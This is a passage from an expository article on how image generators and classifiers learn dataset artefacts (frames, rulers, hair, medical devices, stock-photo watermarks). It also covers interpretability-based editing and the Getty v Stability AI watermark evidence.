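Adding a frame to a picture doesn't change the lesion, so a classifier that ignored frames would give the same answer with or without one. The experiment used 25 artefacts, pasted on one at a time: five frames, five rulers and five examples each of three types of hair. The hair and rulers were cut out of real pictures along their outlines.

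The test set had 7,530 real images, 1,021 of them malignant. Classifiers were trained on real images alone, on real images plus 15,000 generated malignant ones, and on generated images alone. The table gives the results for frames, averaged over the five. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training images | Diagnoses changed | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant | F1 without frame | F1 with frame |
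|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 24 | 104 | 92.0 | 89.0 |
| Real plus conditional GAN | 223 | 40 | 183 | 89.7 | 84.9 |
| Real plus separate GAN | 59 | 22 | 37 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Conditional GAN only | 290 | 125 | 165 | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| Separate GANs only | 413 | 297 | 116 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

Classifiers trained only on generated images appear to depend on frames two or three times as much as the one trained on real images, but this may reflect their much lower accuracy. A less accurate classifier is likely to have more images near the border between the two diagnoses, where almost any disturbance can change the result.

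The results for the other artefacts suggest that this happened. The classifier trained on the separate GANs' output changed its diagnosis 3 times as often as the one trained on real images when the researchers pasted in a frame, but 10 times as often when they pasted in dense hair (1,089 changes against 109). Its high total for frames is therefore little evidence that it was sensitive to frames in particular.

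The direction of the changes is more informative. A classifier that had learned to associate frames with cancer should mostly change its diagnoses from benign to malignant. The one trained on real images did so in 104 of 129 cases. The one trained only on the separate GANs' images mostly switched the other way, although 38% of its malignant training images had frames. It may instead have learned to recognise slight flaws peculiar to one GAN. Its benign and malignant images came from two different GANs, so any such flaw would have revealed the diagnosis during training but been useless on real photographs.

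The classifiers rank differently again by loss in F1. Frames lowered F1 by about one point for the classifiers trained only on generated images and by three points for the classifier trained on real images. Many of the changed diagnoses must have corrected earlier mistakes, which is more likely when a classifier makes more mistakes to begin with.

The remaining three classifiers, which all trained on real images, have F1 scores within about two points of one another. Adding the conditional GAN's images raised the number of changes from 129 to 223, mostly towards malignant, as we would expect from amplification. Adding the separate GAN's images lowered the number to 59. The frequency of frames can't explain this difference, because frames appear in about 34% of the malignant training images in the first case and 35% in the second. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that conditional GANs tie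 artefacts more closely to one class.

The differences are also uncertain. For the classifier trained on real images, the number of changes varied widely between the five frames, with a standard deviation of 119, an average of 129 and a median of 77. Large frames usually pushed the diagnosis towards malignant and thin ones towards benign, so a different choice of five frames could have given quite different totals. The researchers also tried several ways of mixing real and generated images and reported the best one, which may make the figure of 59 look better.

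A fairer comparison would vary only the correlation in the training data. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) designed such a test in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. They assembled training sets of real images, with the artefact in 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive cases, and trained a classifier on each set. If adding or removing the artefact changes the predictions more for classifiers trained on sets with a higher percentage, the correlation is a likely cause.

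They also replaced the pasting with a diffusion model, because a pacemaker is harder to cut and paste than a ruler. The program adds noise to a real image, then removes it while a separate classifier steers the result towards "pacemaker" or "no pacemaker". To protect the rest of the picture, each step keeps the changes only inside a mask M:

x′ = M · x_edited + (1 − M) · x_original

The program finds the mask automatically by comparing the edited picture with the original. The test can therefore remove artefacts as well as add them, but any other change inside the mask could also affect the diagnosis.

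### Cleaning the pictures before training

The obvious remedy is to remove the artefacts before training. In *SkinGenBench*, Pritam, O and Jain (2025) tried this on hair and rulers with DullRazor, a program that finds thin dark lines and fills them in with the surrounding colours. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA and a diffusion model on both the cleaned and the original pictures. Cleaning improved the GAN's FID from 79.4 to 65.5 but worsened the diffusion model's from 83.0 to 90.2. Classifiers trained with the generated melanomas gained little from the cleaning. Pritam and colleagues suspect that it also erased texture that matters for the diagnosis. This is plausible, because lesions contain thin dark lines of their own. A filter for thin lines would presumably leave a thick black frame in place.

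Cleaning can also add a new artefact. In *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion*, Abdulkadir (2026) trained a diffusion model on photographs of chronic wounds and then fine-tuned it on ulcers of leprosy patients. Many of the leprosy photographs show a colour card, which photographers place beside the wound to calibrate the colours. An AI model located the cards, and a program covered each one with a rectangle in the average colour of its surroundings. This changed 313 of the 764 photographs (41.0%).

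The fine-tuned model then drew flat rectangles. An automatic detector flagged an image if small blocks of almost uniform colour covered more than 5% of it. It flagged 5 of 18 generated images (27.8%) and 19.0% of 242 real close-ups. Abdulkadir says that 18 images are too few to show an increase, and a generator with a true rate of 19% would produce five or more flagged images about a quarter of the time. The real close-ups also seem to come from the photographs as they were before the cards were covered, so they aren't the right baseline for measuring amplification.

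A second training run gave clearer evidence, though without a count. Many of the fine-tuned model's images contained flat rectangles, paper forms, screens and card-like objects. The model rarely produced any of these before fine-tuning, so it very probably learned them from the leprosy photographs.

The rectangles may have improved the model's score. Fine-tuning reduced the Kernel Inception Distance, a metric related to FID that works better with few images, from 0.167 to 0.089. Some of the real test images have the same rectangles, so part of the closer match could come from copying them, which can also improve FID.

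Cleaning the training data does not remove flaws that the network adds. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) compares four GANs trained on melanoma pictures. One of them, StyleGAN3-R, produced a mesh or grid pattern over a substantial proportion of its images. The study attributes the pattern to that network's strict rules for how features behave when they shift or rotate, which makes it an architecture artefact. This is a problem for melanoma images because dermatologists look for a net-like pattern of pigment when they diagnose the disease.

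### Pacemakers and tubes in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays contain artefacts that are medically linked to the disease. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, after diagnosing it. A classifier that relies on the drain therefore does well on patients already being treated but may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 170,000 chest X-rays and used it to edit real ones. When they asked for an X-ray without an enlarged heart, the model also removed the pacemaker but left the other devices in place. The training captions mention only "support devices", so the model must have learned from the images to tell pacemakers from other devices. Patients with an enlarged heart often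 need a pacemaker, and long-term pacing can enlarge the heart, but treating the heart wouldn't make the device disappear. The researchers showed examples of this but didn't count how often it happened.

Models of this kind don't always link devices to disease. In *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), a similar model removed fluid from around the lungs but left the pacemaker unchanged, even though fluid and devices are correlated in that dataset. The paper again shows only a selection of pictures.

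Guidance can make such edits worse. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, point out that a single guidance setting strengthens every attribute in the description, including those that should stay as they are. They give each group of attributes its own strength. For a disease and a device, the sampler then aims for

p(x) · p(disease|x)^ω₁ · p(device|x)^ω₂

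so a user can strengthen the change in the disease with a high ω₁ and keep ω₂ low. This requires a separate label for the device. It would be of limited use for the pacemakers, which share the label "support devices" with every tube and wire.

A generator may also fail to draw a device on request. *Building Foreign Object Segmentation datasets for Chest X-Rays with Synthetic-trained proposals* (2025) tested RoentGen-v2, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, with detailed prompts. The model drew a dense patch in the lung when prompted, but not a pacemaker or lung coils. This is only one illustration with one model, but it shows that a model can handle particular devices badly even when the broad label covering them is common.

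Nobody seems to have counted devices in generated chest X-rays as Mikołajczyk and colleagues counted frames. Such a count would need experienced annotators. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed three radiologists pairs of real and generated X-rays and asked which one was generated. When the radiologists committed to an answer, they were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The two less experienced ones sometimes picked the real X-ray because they mistook a pacemaker, a catheter or surgical clips for the generator's mistakes.

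## Watermark text in generated churches: finding and editing the cause inside the network

Counts like those for frames and rulers show how often a generator draws an artefact, but not which part of the network produces it. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked inside a generator for the cause of watermark text and removed the text by changing a single layer.

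The generator was a StyleGAN2 model trained on church photographs from LSUN, a large collection of scene images. It sometimes produces text resembling the stock-photo watermarks on some training photographs, either across the middle of the image or along the bottom. Of 1,000 generated images, 64 had text in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom. Some images may have had both, so between 6.4% and 9% had text.

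This model takes only random numbers as input, with no class label. Unlike the watermarks on ImageNet's carton images, the text is therefore associated with the whole dataset, and the rate to compare is the share of all images that show it. Bau and colleagues don't report that share for the 126,000 training photographs, so it is unclear whether the model produces watermarks more often, less often or as often as they appear in the training data. They also ran the model with truncation at 0.5, and the untruncated model may well produce watermarks at a different rate.

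### Matching units to parts of a picture

To find the source of the text, they started with a method from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*. Each layer of a generator holds a stack of small maps, called units, with one number for each location in the picture. Some units have high values wherever the finished picture will show a particular kind of object, such as a tree. To test this, the method enlarges a unit's map to the size of the picture, marks the area where it exceeds a threshold, and compares that area with the one that a separate program has labelled "tree":

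IoU = area in both / area in at least one

One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes with a score of 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match.

A unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them. The second step therefore tests for causation by setting a group of units to zero or forcing them to a high value while everything else stays fixed. The group's causal effect on trees is the average amount of tree in the picture with the units forced on, minus the average amount with them set to zero.

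In a generator of conference room images, zeroing 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, and zeroing other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the generator never learned to leave chairs out because a conference room needs them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, which nearly always have them.

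*GAN Dissection* also dealt with architecture artefacts. A person took about ten minutes to find 20 units that were most active in visibly flawed images. In a sample of images that strongly activated these units, zeroing the units improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Removing watermarks probably wouldn't improve the FID as much, because some real photographs have them too, and a generator that draws them at the right rate is closer to its training data than one that never does.

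Programs that label objects can also overlook dataset artefacts. One unit in a generator of living rooms consistently responded to white letterbox bars, which very probably come from the training photographs. The automatic comparison found no good match because the labelling program had no category for them, so someone had to identify the pattern by looking at the pictures that activated the unit.

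For the churches, Bau and colleagues marked the text by hand in ten generated images. They then gave each unit a score:

score = sum over marked locations of (unit's value)² / (unit's usual variance)

This favours units that are unusually active where there is text. They zeroed the 30 highest-scoring units, and then the top 60. The table gives the number of visible watermarks in 1,000 images. The last row is for the edit described next.

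| Change to the network | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 30 units removed all the text in the middle and most of the text at the bottom. Zeroing 60 removed little more text and began to distort the churches. A unit that helps to draw letters may also help to draw window bars or railings, and zeroing it removes its contribution to all of them.

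### A layer as a memory

The edit changes how the layer combines its units, without switching any of them off. At each location, a layer receives a list of numbers k, the key, and turns it into another list v, the value, which describes what to draw in a small patch around that location. Leaving aside some further steps, the layer does this by multiplying the key by a matrix of weights W:

v = Wk

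In Bau and colleagues' example, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304 (256 features at each location in a 3-by-3 patch), so the matrix has about 1.2 million weights. They found that the same key tends to match similar things in different images. One can therefore think of the layer as a memory that looks up a key, such as "edge of a tower", and returns instructions for drawing it.

A matrix with 512 columns can store at most 512 unrelated keys without error. A generator needs far more, so the memory has to compromise. If the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V are the values that belong to them, the best compromise is the matrix W₀ that minimises the total squared error ‖V − WK‖². This is ordinary least squares, and its solution satisfies

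W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.

Now suppose that one key k\* currently produces a watermark, and we want it to produce a different value v\*, such as a plain wall. The new matrix W₁ should still keep the error on all the old pairs as small as possible, but it must satisfy W₁k\* = v\* exactly. Adding this constraint to the least-squares problem adds one term to the solution:

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

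Here Λ is a list of unknown multipliers, one for each number in a value. Replacing VKᵀ with W₀KKᵀ and writing C for KKᵀ gives

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C records how strongly each pair of numbers in the keys tends to occur together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The list C⁻¹k\* is the direction of the edit. It depends on the key we want to change and on the statistics of all the keys, but not on the new value. The new value only affects Λ:

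Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value we want the layer to return and the value it returns now. The edit can alter all 1.2 million weights, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same list, C⁻¹k\*, which makes it a rank-one edit.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose a key has just two numbers, one for wall and one for text, and a value has two numbers for how much stone and how much lettering to draw. The original layer copies the key, so W₀ is the identity matrix. Among ten locations, nine are plain wall, with key (1, 0), and one is wall with a watermark, with key (1, 1). Adding up the products gives

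C = [10 1; 1 1] and C⁻¹ = (1/9) · [1 −1; −1 10]

with a semicolon between the rows. The key to change is k\* = (1, 1), and its new value should be v\* = (1, 0), which is stone without lettering. The direction is

C⁻¹k\* = (1/9) · (1 − 1, −1 + 10) = (0, 1)

so the edit responds only to text, although the key itself contains wall and text in equal parts. The reason is that wall is common in the other keys and text isn't. The denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 1, so Λ = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1), and the new matrix is

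W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] + [0 0; 0 −1] = [1 0; 0 0]

The watermarked location now gives (1, 0), as intended, and plain wall still gives (1, 0).

Without C⁻¹, the direction would be (1, 1). The edit would still correct the watermarked location, but it would also damage the nine plain walls, each of which would give (1, −0.5).

The edit can still damage things that resemble the watermark. Suppose an eleventh location shows a carved inscription, with key (0, 1). Repeating the calculation gives W₁ = [1 0; −0.1 0.1]. The plain walls hardly change, but the inscription's lettering falls from 1 to 0.1, because the method preserves the outputs for common keys more closely than those for rare ones.

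### Applying the edit to the churches

The real layer also normalises its features and adjusts them in other ways, so the formula for Λ doesn't hold exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction and use gradient descent to look for a Λ that brings the layer's output close to the target.

The ten marked images contain many watermark keys. To get a single direction from them, the program first multiplies the keys by C^(−1/2), which gives less weight to features that are often active. It then finds the direction that the rescaled keys have most in common and multiplies it by C^(−1/2) again. For a single key k\*, the result points the same way as C⁻¹k\*.

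For the target, they used one image in which zeroing 30 units had removed the watermark. Although the edit changed only a single direction, it worked better than zeroing the 30 units, leaving no visible text in 1,000 images.

The edit left no marks in 1,000 images, so its true rate is probably below 0.3%. Its advantage over zeroing is less certain. Zeroing 30 units left six marks. If the two methods left equally many marks on average, all six marks would come from the same method about 3% of the time. For the four marks left by zeroing 60 units, the probability is about 12%. The better argument for the edit is that it removed the text without distorting the churches, but the evidence for this is example images, because the researchers didn't measure side effects in this experiment.

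The researchers replaced church domes with spires in 10,000 images and measured how much the rest of each picture changed. When they restricted changes to ten directions in one layer, the edit converted 92% of the dome pixels, and the visible difference elsewhere was 0.02 on a scale where 0 means no difference. Optimising the same layer without restricting the direction converted 81% of the dome pixels, with a difference of 0.29 elsewhere. Retraining all the weights converted 41%, with a difference of 0.36. Restricting the direction therefore seems to protect the rest of the picture.

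This edit doesn't prove that the watermark was stored in this one direction. In another experiment, the same method put hats on horses, although the training data had no horses with hats and the original model never drew any. The edit can evidently add a rule that wasn't there, so it might also suppress text that forms in other layers. Still, the church text clearly had a compact representation at this point in the network, and one could suppress it separately from the church.

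### Why hands on a fish could be harder

A watermark is overlaid on the image of a church and is unrelated to the building's shape, whereas a hand holding a fish covers part of the fish, bends around it and casts a shadow on it. Removing the fingers could therefore leave a dent or a shadow. Bau and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed glasses from generated faces. They needed three directions, and the edit removed most of the glasses but left the side arms on some faces, as well as the distortion of the skin behind the lenses.

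The edit also needs a clean example as its target. Behind a watermark there is usually more wall or sky, and zeroing some units was enough to produce such an example. Behind the fingers, the network would have to draw scales and fins. If zeroing the hand units also damages the fish, the user has to copy the missing part from another generated image, which the method allows. That is easy if the generator sometimes draws a whole fish without hands, but the published BigGAN tench images all show an angler.

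The statistics of the keys matter too. In the example with two numbers, the nine plain walls made it possible to tell text from wall. If every fish came with a hand, the numbers for fish and hand would always rise together, C would have no inverse, and the keys could not be used to tell them apart. A generator that has never learned to leave something out may also have no good alternative to draw, as the chairs in the conference rooms suggest.

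BigGAN also uses the same layers for a thousand categories, so an edit that removed fingers from images of tench could affect images of people holding microphones or dumbbells. The severity would depend on how much the keys for a hand differ between labels. The edit may still be possible, particularly as Xu and colleagues changed the angler in DiT while leaving the fish almost unchanged. But the success with the churches is weak evidence that it would work for hands.

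### Locating text in diffusion models

One can also change the layers of a diffusion model separately. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which words appear in an image. While generating a picture of a sign with one word on it, they replaced the information that a single attention layer takes from the prompt with information from a prompt for a different word. If the word on the sign changed, that layer was involved.

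In Stable Diffusion 3, only one of 24 attention layers had a strong effect (0.23% of the model's parameters). In DeepFloyd IF it was one of 22 (0.21%), and in Stable Diffusion XL three of 70 (0.61%). Replacing the information in these layers changed the word but kept most of the picture.

That suggests written text is as localized as it was in the church generator. However, these prompts asked for the text, and the method traces how the request affects the image. Watermarks usually appear without being requested, as those of Getty Images and Shutterstock later did, so they could arise in quite different layers.

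Researchers disagree about whether diffusion models store copied training images in a small part of the network. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't keep them in one place, and that different methods pick out inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues that the signals are concentrated in a few small components of the early layers. The components it selects contain 61.4% of the neurons that an earlier method had identified, though the significance of that overlap depends on how many components are selected. A watermark that appears on many different pictures is a learned pattern rather than a copy of one image, and may be easier to locate.

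### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a model's internal activations h as a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a moustache. The rank-one edit needs marked images to find its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions in advance, and someone then has to work out what they mean. *SAeUron* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion's activations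 at every denoising step, treating each location in the picture as a separate example.

The test most relevant to spurious correlations concerns faces. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a diffusion model trained without labels on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The model generates about seven women for every three men. To find the responsible features, they trained a small classifier F that estimates gender from the model's internal features, and computed for each feature s_i

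S(s_i) = (s_i − s_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_i dα

where s is the full list of features in a generated image and s′ is a reference list. The integral adds up how strongly F responds to feature i as the features move from the reference to their actual values. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the features with the highest totals.

This lowered the gender imbalance score from 0.226 to 0.002. The score is the distance from an even split. For two groups it equals √2 times the majority's excess over one half, so the share of women fell from about 66% to almost exactly 50%. The scores for age (0.592 to 0.401) and race (0.718 to 0.447) also fell but stayed well above zero.

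When they picked the most active features instead of those with the greatest effect on F, the gender imbalance rose to 0.303. Activity alone was a poor guide to causation in this case, although it had worked well enough for the church text. The sparse autoencoder itself may be less important for reducing the imbalance. An older method without one reached 0.003 with a slightly better FID, but Shi and colleagues say it can produce images with visible flaws.

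Attributes can also overlap inside a model. The features for short hair and a moustache both contributed to gender, while the feature for a face turned to the side was linked to both gender and age, because such faces often appear in images of older men. Changing that feature to balance men and women could also change the range of ages. The experiment didn't test whether the method would weaken a particular correlation, such as the one between blond hair and gender.

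### Finding a feature and changing it

A feature that reliably shows where an object is may still be a poor tool for removing it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoders on two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each located objects such as horses or birds well. But when they pushed the corresponding features to negative values, between 43% and 61% of the images had visible flaws, such as large grey patches, compared with 1% to 2% of unedited images. An AI model checked the images and probably undercounted the flawed ones. In a smaller sample, it found flaws in 39.5% of the images from one method, while people found them in 90.7%.

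The likely reason is that pushing features this far produces activations that never occur in the diffusion model's normal use. For the four autoencoders, between 19% and 84% of the changed values fell outside the original range. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the features only to find the object, and replaced the activations there with ones from random locations elsewhere in the same image. This reduced the share of flawed images to between 8% and 22.5%.

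The replacement had to include the immediate surroundings. With one of the autoencoders, replacing only the detected locations removed the object in 49% of images, compared with 85% when neighbouring locations were included. Replacing the surroundings would probably be harmless for a watermark on a wall, but for a finger next to a fish it would also alter the fish. When the same autoencoder was used to remove people, 31.4% of the images had flaws with or without replacement.

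Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, also found that an interpretable feature can't always be used to control the image. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders and tested single features on 1,000 small edits. In one example, doubling the strength of a feature for a red dress brought the dress no closer to the description but nearly doubled the changes in the rest of the picture. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a network may still be able to draw something that no longer appears in its images.

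So far, sparse autoencoders have revealed dataset artefacts mainly in networks that recognise images. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a feature for hands in an object detector. The feature was associated with predictions of knives and mobile phones, even in pictures where those objects were absent or unclear.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the idea to a classifier for collapsed lungs. An AI agent receives X-rays with one feature's most active areas highlighted, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely the feature is to be a shortcut, such as a drain, an image border or printed text. The same procedure could in principle sort the features of an X-ray generator, and one could then count drains before and after an edit, as Bau and colleagues did with watermarks. No such count exists yet for diffusion models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*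 (2026) cautions that sparse autoencoders, though promising when spurious features are simple, often fail on data unlike their training data.

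## Stock-agency watermarks in Stable Diffusion and in video models

The wording of a prompt strongly affects whether Stable Diffusion produces a watermark, whereas the church generator takes no prompt and can put watermark text on any image. Much of the evidence comes from a High Court case in London, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty Images, a stock-photo agency that also owns iStock, sued Stability AI, which supplied the computing power for the first versions of Stable Diffusion and developed the later ones. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, devoted more than a hundred paragraphs of her judgment to watermarks.

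For each version of the model, Getty had to show that somebody in the UK had probably generated at least one image with a Getty Images mark and at least one with an iStock mark. It didn't have to show how often this happened, and neither side measured the frequency well.

### How the marks got in

Every picture on Getty's websites carries a grey translucent banner with the name Getty Images or iStock. Paying customers get a copy without it. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from subsets of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions, and Stability accepted that some of the addresses led to Getty's sites. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty claimed that the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on 12 million of its photos, videos and illustrations. The judge made no finding on the number. The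 subsets contain about 3 billion addresses, so 12 million would be roughly 0.4%, but a mark that is rare overall can still be common among pictures with certain captions.

Getty's technical expert, Professor Farid, and Stability's, Professor Brox, agreed that the model produces watermarks because it was trained on watermarked pictures. They also agreed that the likelihood of a watermark depends at least on the prompt and on how often that watermark appears in the training data. Some prompts produce one very often and others hardly ever.

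The experts called this memorisation but distinguished it from copying a whole picture, which a model usually does because the picture appeared many times in training. They cited a study that found such copying for pictures with 200 to 3,000 duplicates. To learn a watermark, the model probably has to see it on many different pictures with different captions. If only one picture had the mark, the model would memorise the picture and the mark together, however often the picture was repeated.

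### Prompts that bring out a mark

Getty's lawyers and Farid tried four kinds of prompt on seven versions of the model. They copied captions from Getty's websites, had ChatGPT reword those captions, made up captions in a similar style, and wrote short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". The table shows how many marked images from these tests Getty relied on. The last two columns give the judge's conclusion on whether a real UK user had probably seen each mark.

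| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts | Getty Images mark in real use | iStock mark in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| v2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes | No |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | Yes | No |
| SD XL 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

These counts can't be turned into rates, because the judgment doesn't give the number of attempts for the older versions. For the last two versions, SD XL and v1.6 (which came out after SD XL despite its number), it reports that Getty made 2,600 attempts and got no watermarks. In separate tests for its copyright claim, Getty got one watermarked image from SD XL and three from v1.6. Three of these four came from copied or reworded captions, and the prompt for the other ended with "Getty Images stock photo".

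The phrase "vector art", meaning digital drawings made of lines and shapes, was the one most clearly linked to a watermark. In August 2022, a user who asked for a factory in this style got four images, at least one with an obvious iStock mark. A message that reached Stability's chief executive in September warned that prompts with this phrase would "very frequently" produce a repeated iStock mark. In Getty's own tests, "vector art" was the only phrase that produced the iStock mark, while "news photo" produced the Getty Images one, so the model had learned to associate each agency's mark with a kind of picture. Brox thought the many news photos on Getty's websites made the Getty Images mark more likely to appear with "news photo".

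The iStock mark does not appear in the v2 results, but this is weak evidence that v2 had stopped producing it, because Getty's list contains only one "vector art" prompt, for a spaceship.

Watermarks also appeared for prompts with no obvious connection to stock photos. Version 2.1 put a Getty mark on an image for the prompt "photo of two girls hugging". A user who asked it for a Japanese temple garden reported that about half the images had something resembling the Getty stamp. Before the first release, a Stability employee had noticed marks on pictures of buildings, about once in every 20 to 25 images.

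Several users tried to get rid of the marks with a negative prompt, which lists things the image should not contain. One wrote that "watermark" or "text" usually worked, but the person with the temple garden still got a faint stamp and a third user many watermarks. A negative prompt can only help if the model has learned to connect the word with the mark, and captions on stock photos presumably seldom mention the watermark.

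### Whether the prompts were contrived

Stability objected that Getty had designed its prompts to produce watermarks and that ordinary users wouldn't write anything like them. Many of the prompts were long news captions with names, places and dates. Ms Varty, who chose or wrote most of them for Getty, agreed that she only wanted the models to produce watermarks and didn't care whether the images looked good.

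To show that people do use captions as prompts, Getty searched 470,000 prompts from its own image generator. It found 690, or about 15 in every 10,000, in which at least five words matched a Getty caption. Of the 10,000 prompts that Stability supplied from users of SD XL and v1.6, only one matched to the same extent. That prompt was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone could have come up with. The judge found no evidence that Stable Diffusion users copied captions. She disregarded prompts that copied, reworded or imitated captions, but accepted that real users would type "vector art" and "news photo". People had used both phrases. One user had asked v1.5, a version outside the case, for a "news photo" of Donald Trump in jail and got an image with a Getty watermark.

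This was a sensible way to decide what had happened to users. If the question is what the model has learned, a contrived prompt is perfectly good evidence. Brox himself said that Getty's tests were valid as a "proof of existence". The two questions are connected by a simple sum. The share of all generated images that carry a mark is

r = Σ q(c) · p_gen(mark|c)

where the sum runs over all prompts c, and q(c) is how often people use each one. Getty's tests showed that p_gen(mark|c) is above zero for certain prompts. They say nothing about q(c), so they can't give r.

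To estimate how often users would get a watermark, Stability took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of what v1 users had typed, and generated 4,000 images with each of v1.4, v2.1, SD XL and v1.6. None had a watermark. If 0.3% of prompts reliably produced one, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time, so the true share for prompts like these is probably below 0.3%. The experts agreed that this test likely underestimates how common watermarks are, because the collection may contain too many prompts from artists, and that Getty's prompts likely overestimate it. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 170,000 watermarked images among the 170 million that users of DreamStudio, Stability's own image-generation website, had made by October 2022.

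In a second test, Stability used 525 of the matching prompts from Getty's generator and made about 2,100 images with each of the same four versions. Only one image may have had marks, and those were badly distorted. A Getty caption alone is therefore not enough to produce the mark. The captions that produced it in Getty's tests all described news and public events, so the subject may matter more than the exact wording. Brox similarly expected the reworded captions to work about as well as the originals because they describe the same things.

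Stability had much better data in the more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated. Its lawyers said that transferring the images would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty decided not to ask for them. A random sample would have been enough to estimate how often watermarks appeared. If one image in a thousand had a watermark, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. Somebody would also have had to decide what counts as a watermark, since the marks vary from a legible logo to what the judge called a "splodge".

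Stability conceded at the start of the trial that watermarks from the v1 models were "non-trivial", both with Getty's prompts and "sporadically" with others. It later explained that this concession referred to worldwide use, and argued that Getty had not proved a single case in the UK. For v2.1, it accepted that watermarks could appear without contrived prompts, but called their number insignificant. The judge relied on both concessions.

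### What filtering achieved

The obvious remedy is to leave watermarked pictures out of the training data, but there is no sign that anyone did this for v1.1. For v1.2, the developers continued training on a set that excluded pictures a detector rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark. The model still produced watermarks, possibly because it started from a network that had already learned them. But v2.0, which was trained from scratch with a filter, also produced Getty watermarks.

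Filters miss some watermarked pictures, which matters most where watermarks are common. Suppose half of the training pictures captioned "vector art" have an iStock mark, and a filter removes 90% of these and none of the clean pictures. Out of every 100 pictures, 5 marked and 50 clean ones remain, so about 9% of the remaining pictures still have the mark. Guidance could then raise that rate in the model's output.

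Stability's internal messages show part of how SD XL came to draw fewer watermarks. In February 2023 an employee wrote that the model in training drew clearly visible watermarks, as expected, because they were "in half of the data". In March a colleague reported that an early version called alpha drew a watermark in "every other generation", and that the later beta version had drawn none so far. If the two messages refer to similar training data, the model reproduced watermarks about as often as they appeared in the data, but the remarks are casual and may concern different models. Others still saw watermarks at the time, but did not always make clear in which version.

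In March, the team was removing watermarks from the data, and one employee suggested returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with the cleaned pictures. The model also began to draw random furniture, possibly as a side effect of this work. An employee thought the furniture was somehow related to the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or some added function.

After SD XL's release, Getty's staff and lawyers searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit but found no watermarked image from an ordinary user. Getty argued that people might discard such images without complaining. The judge wasn't persuaded, since users had complained on Reddit about earlier versions. She inferred that the filtering had worked, and Brox also assumed that the filtering had improved. That seems the most likely explanation, but SD XL differs from v2.1 in other ways, including its text encoders,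 so comparing the released versions doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The difference between alpha and beta is better evidence, but it rests on one employee's impression.

### The ruling and the appeals

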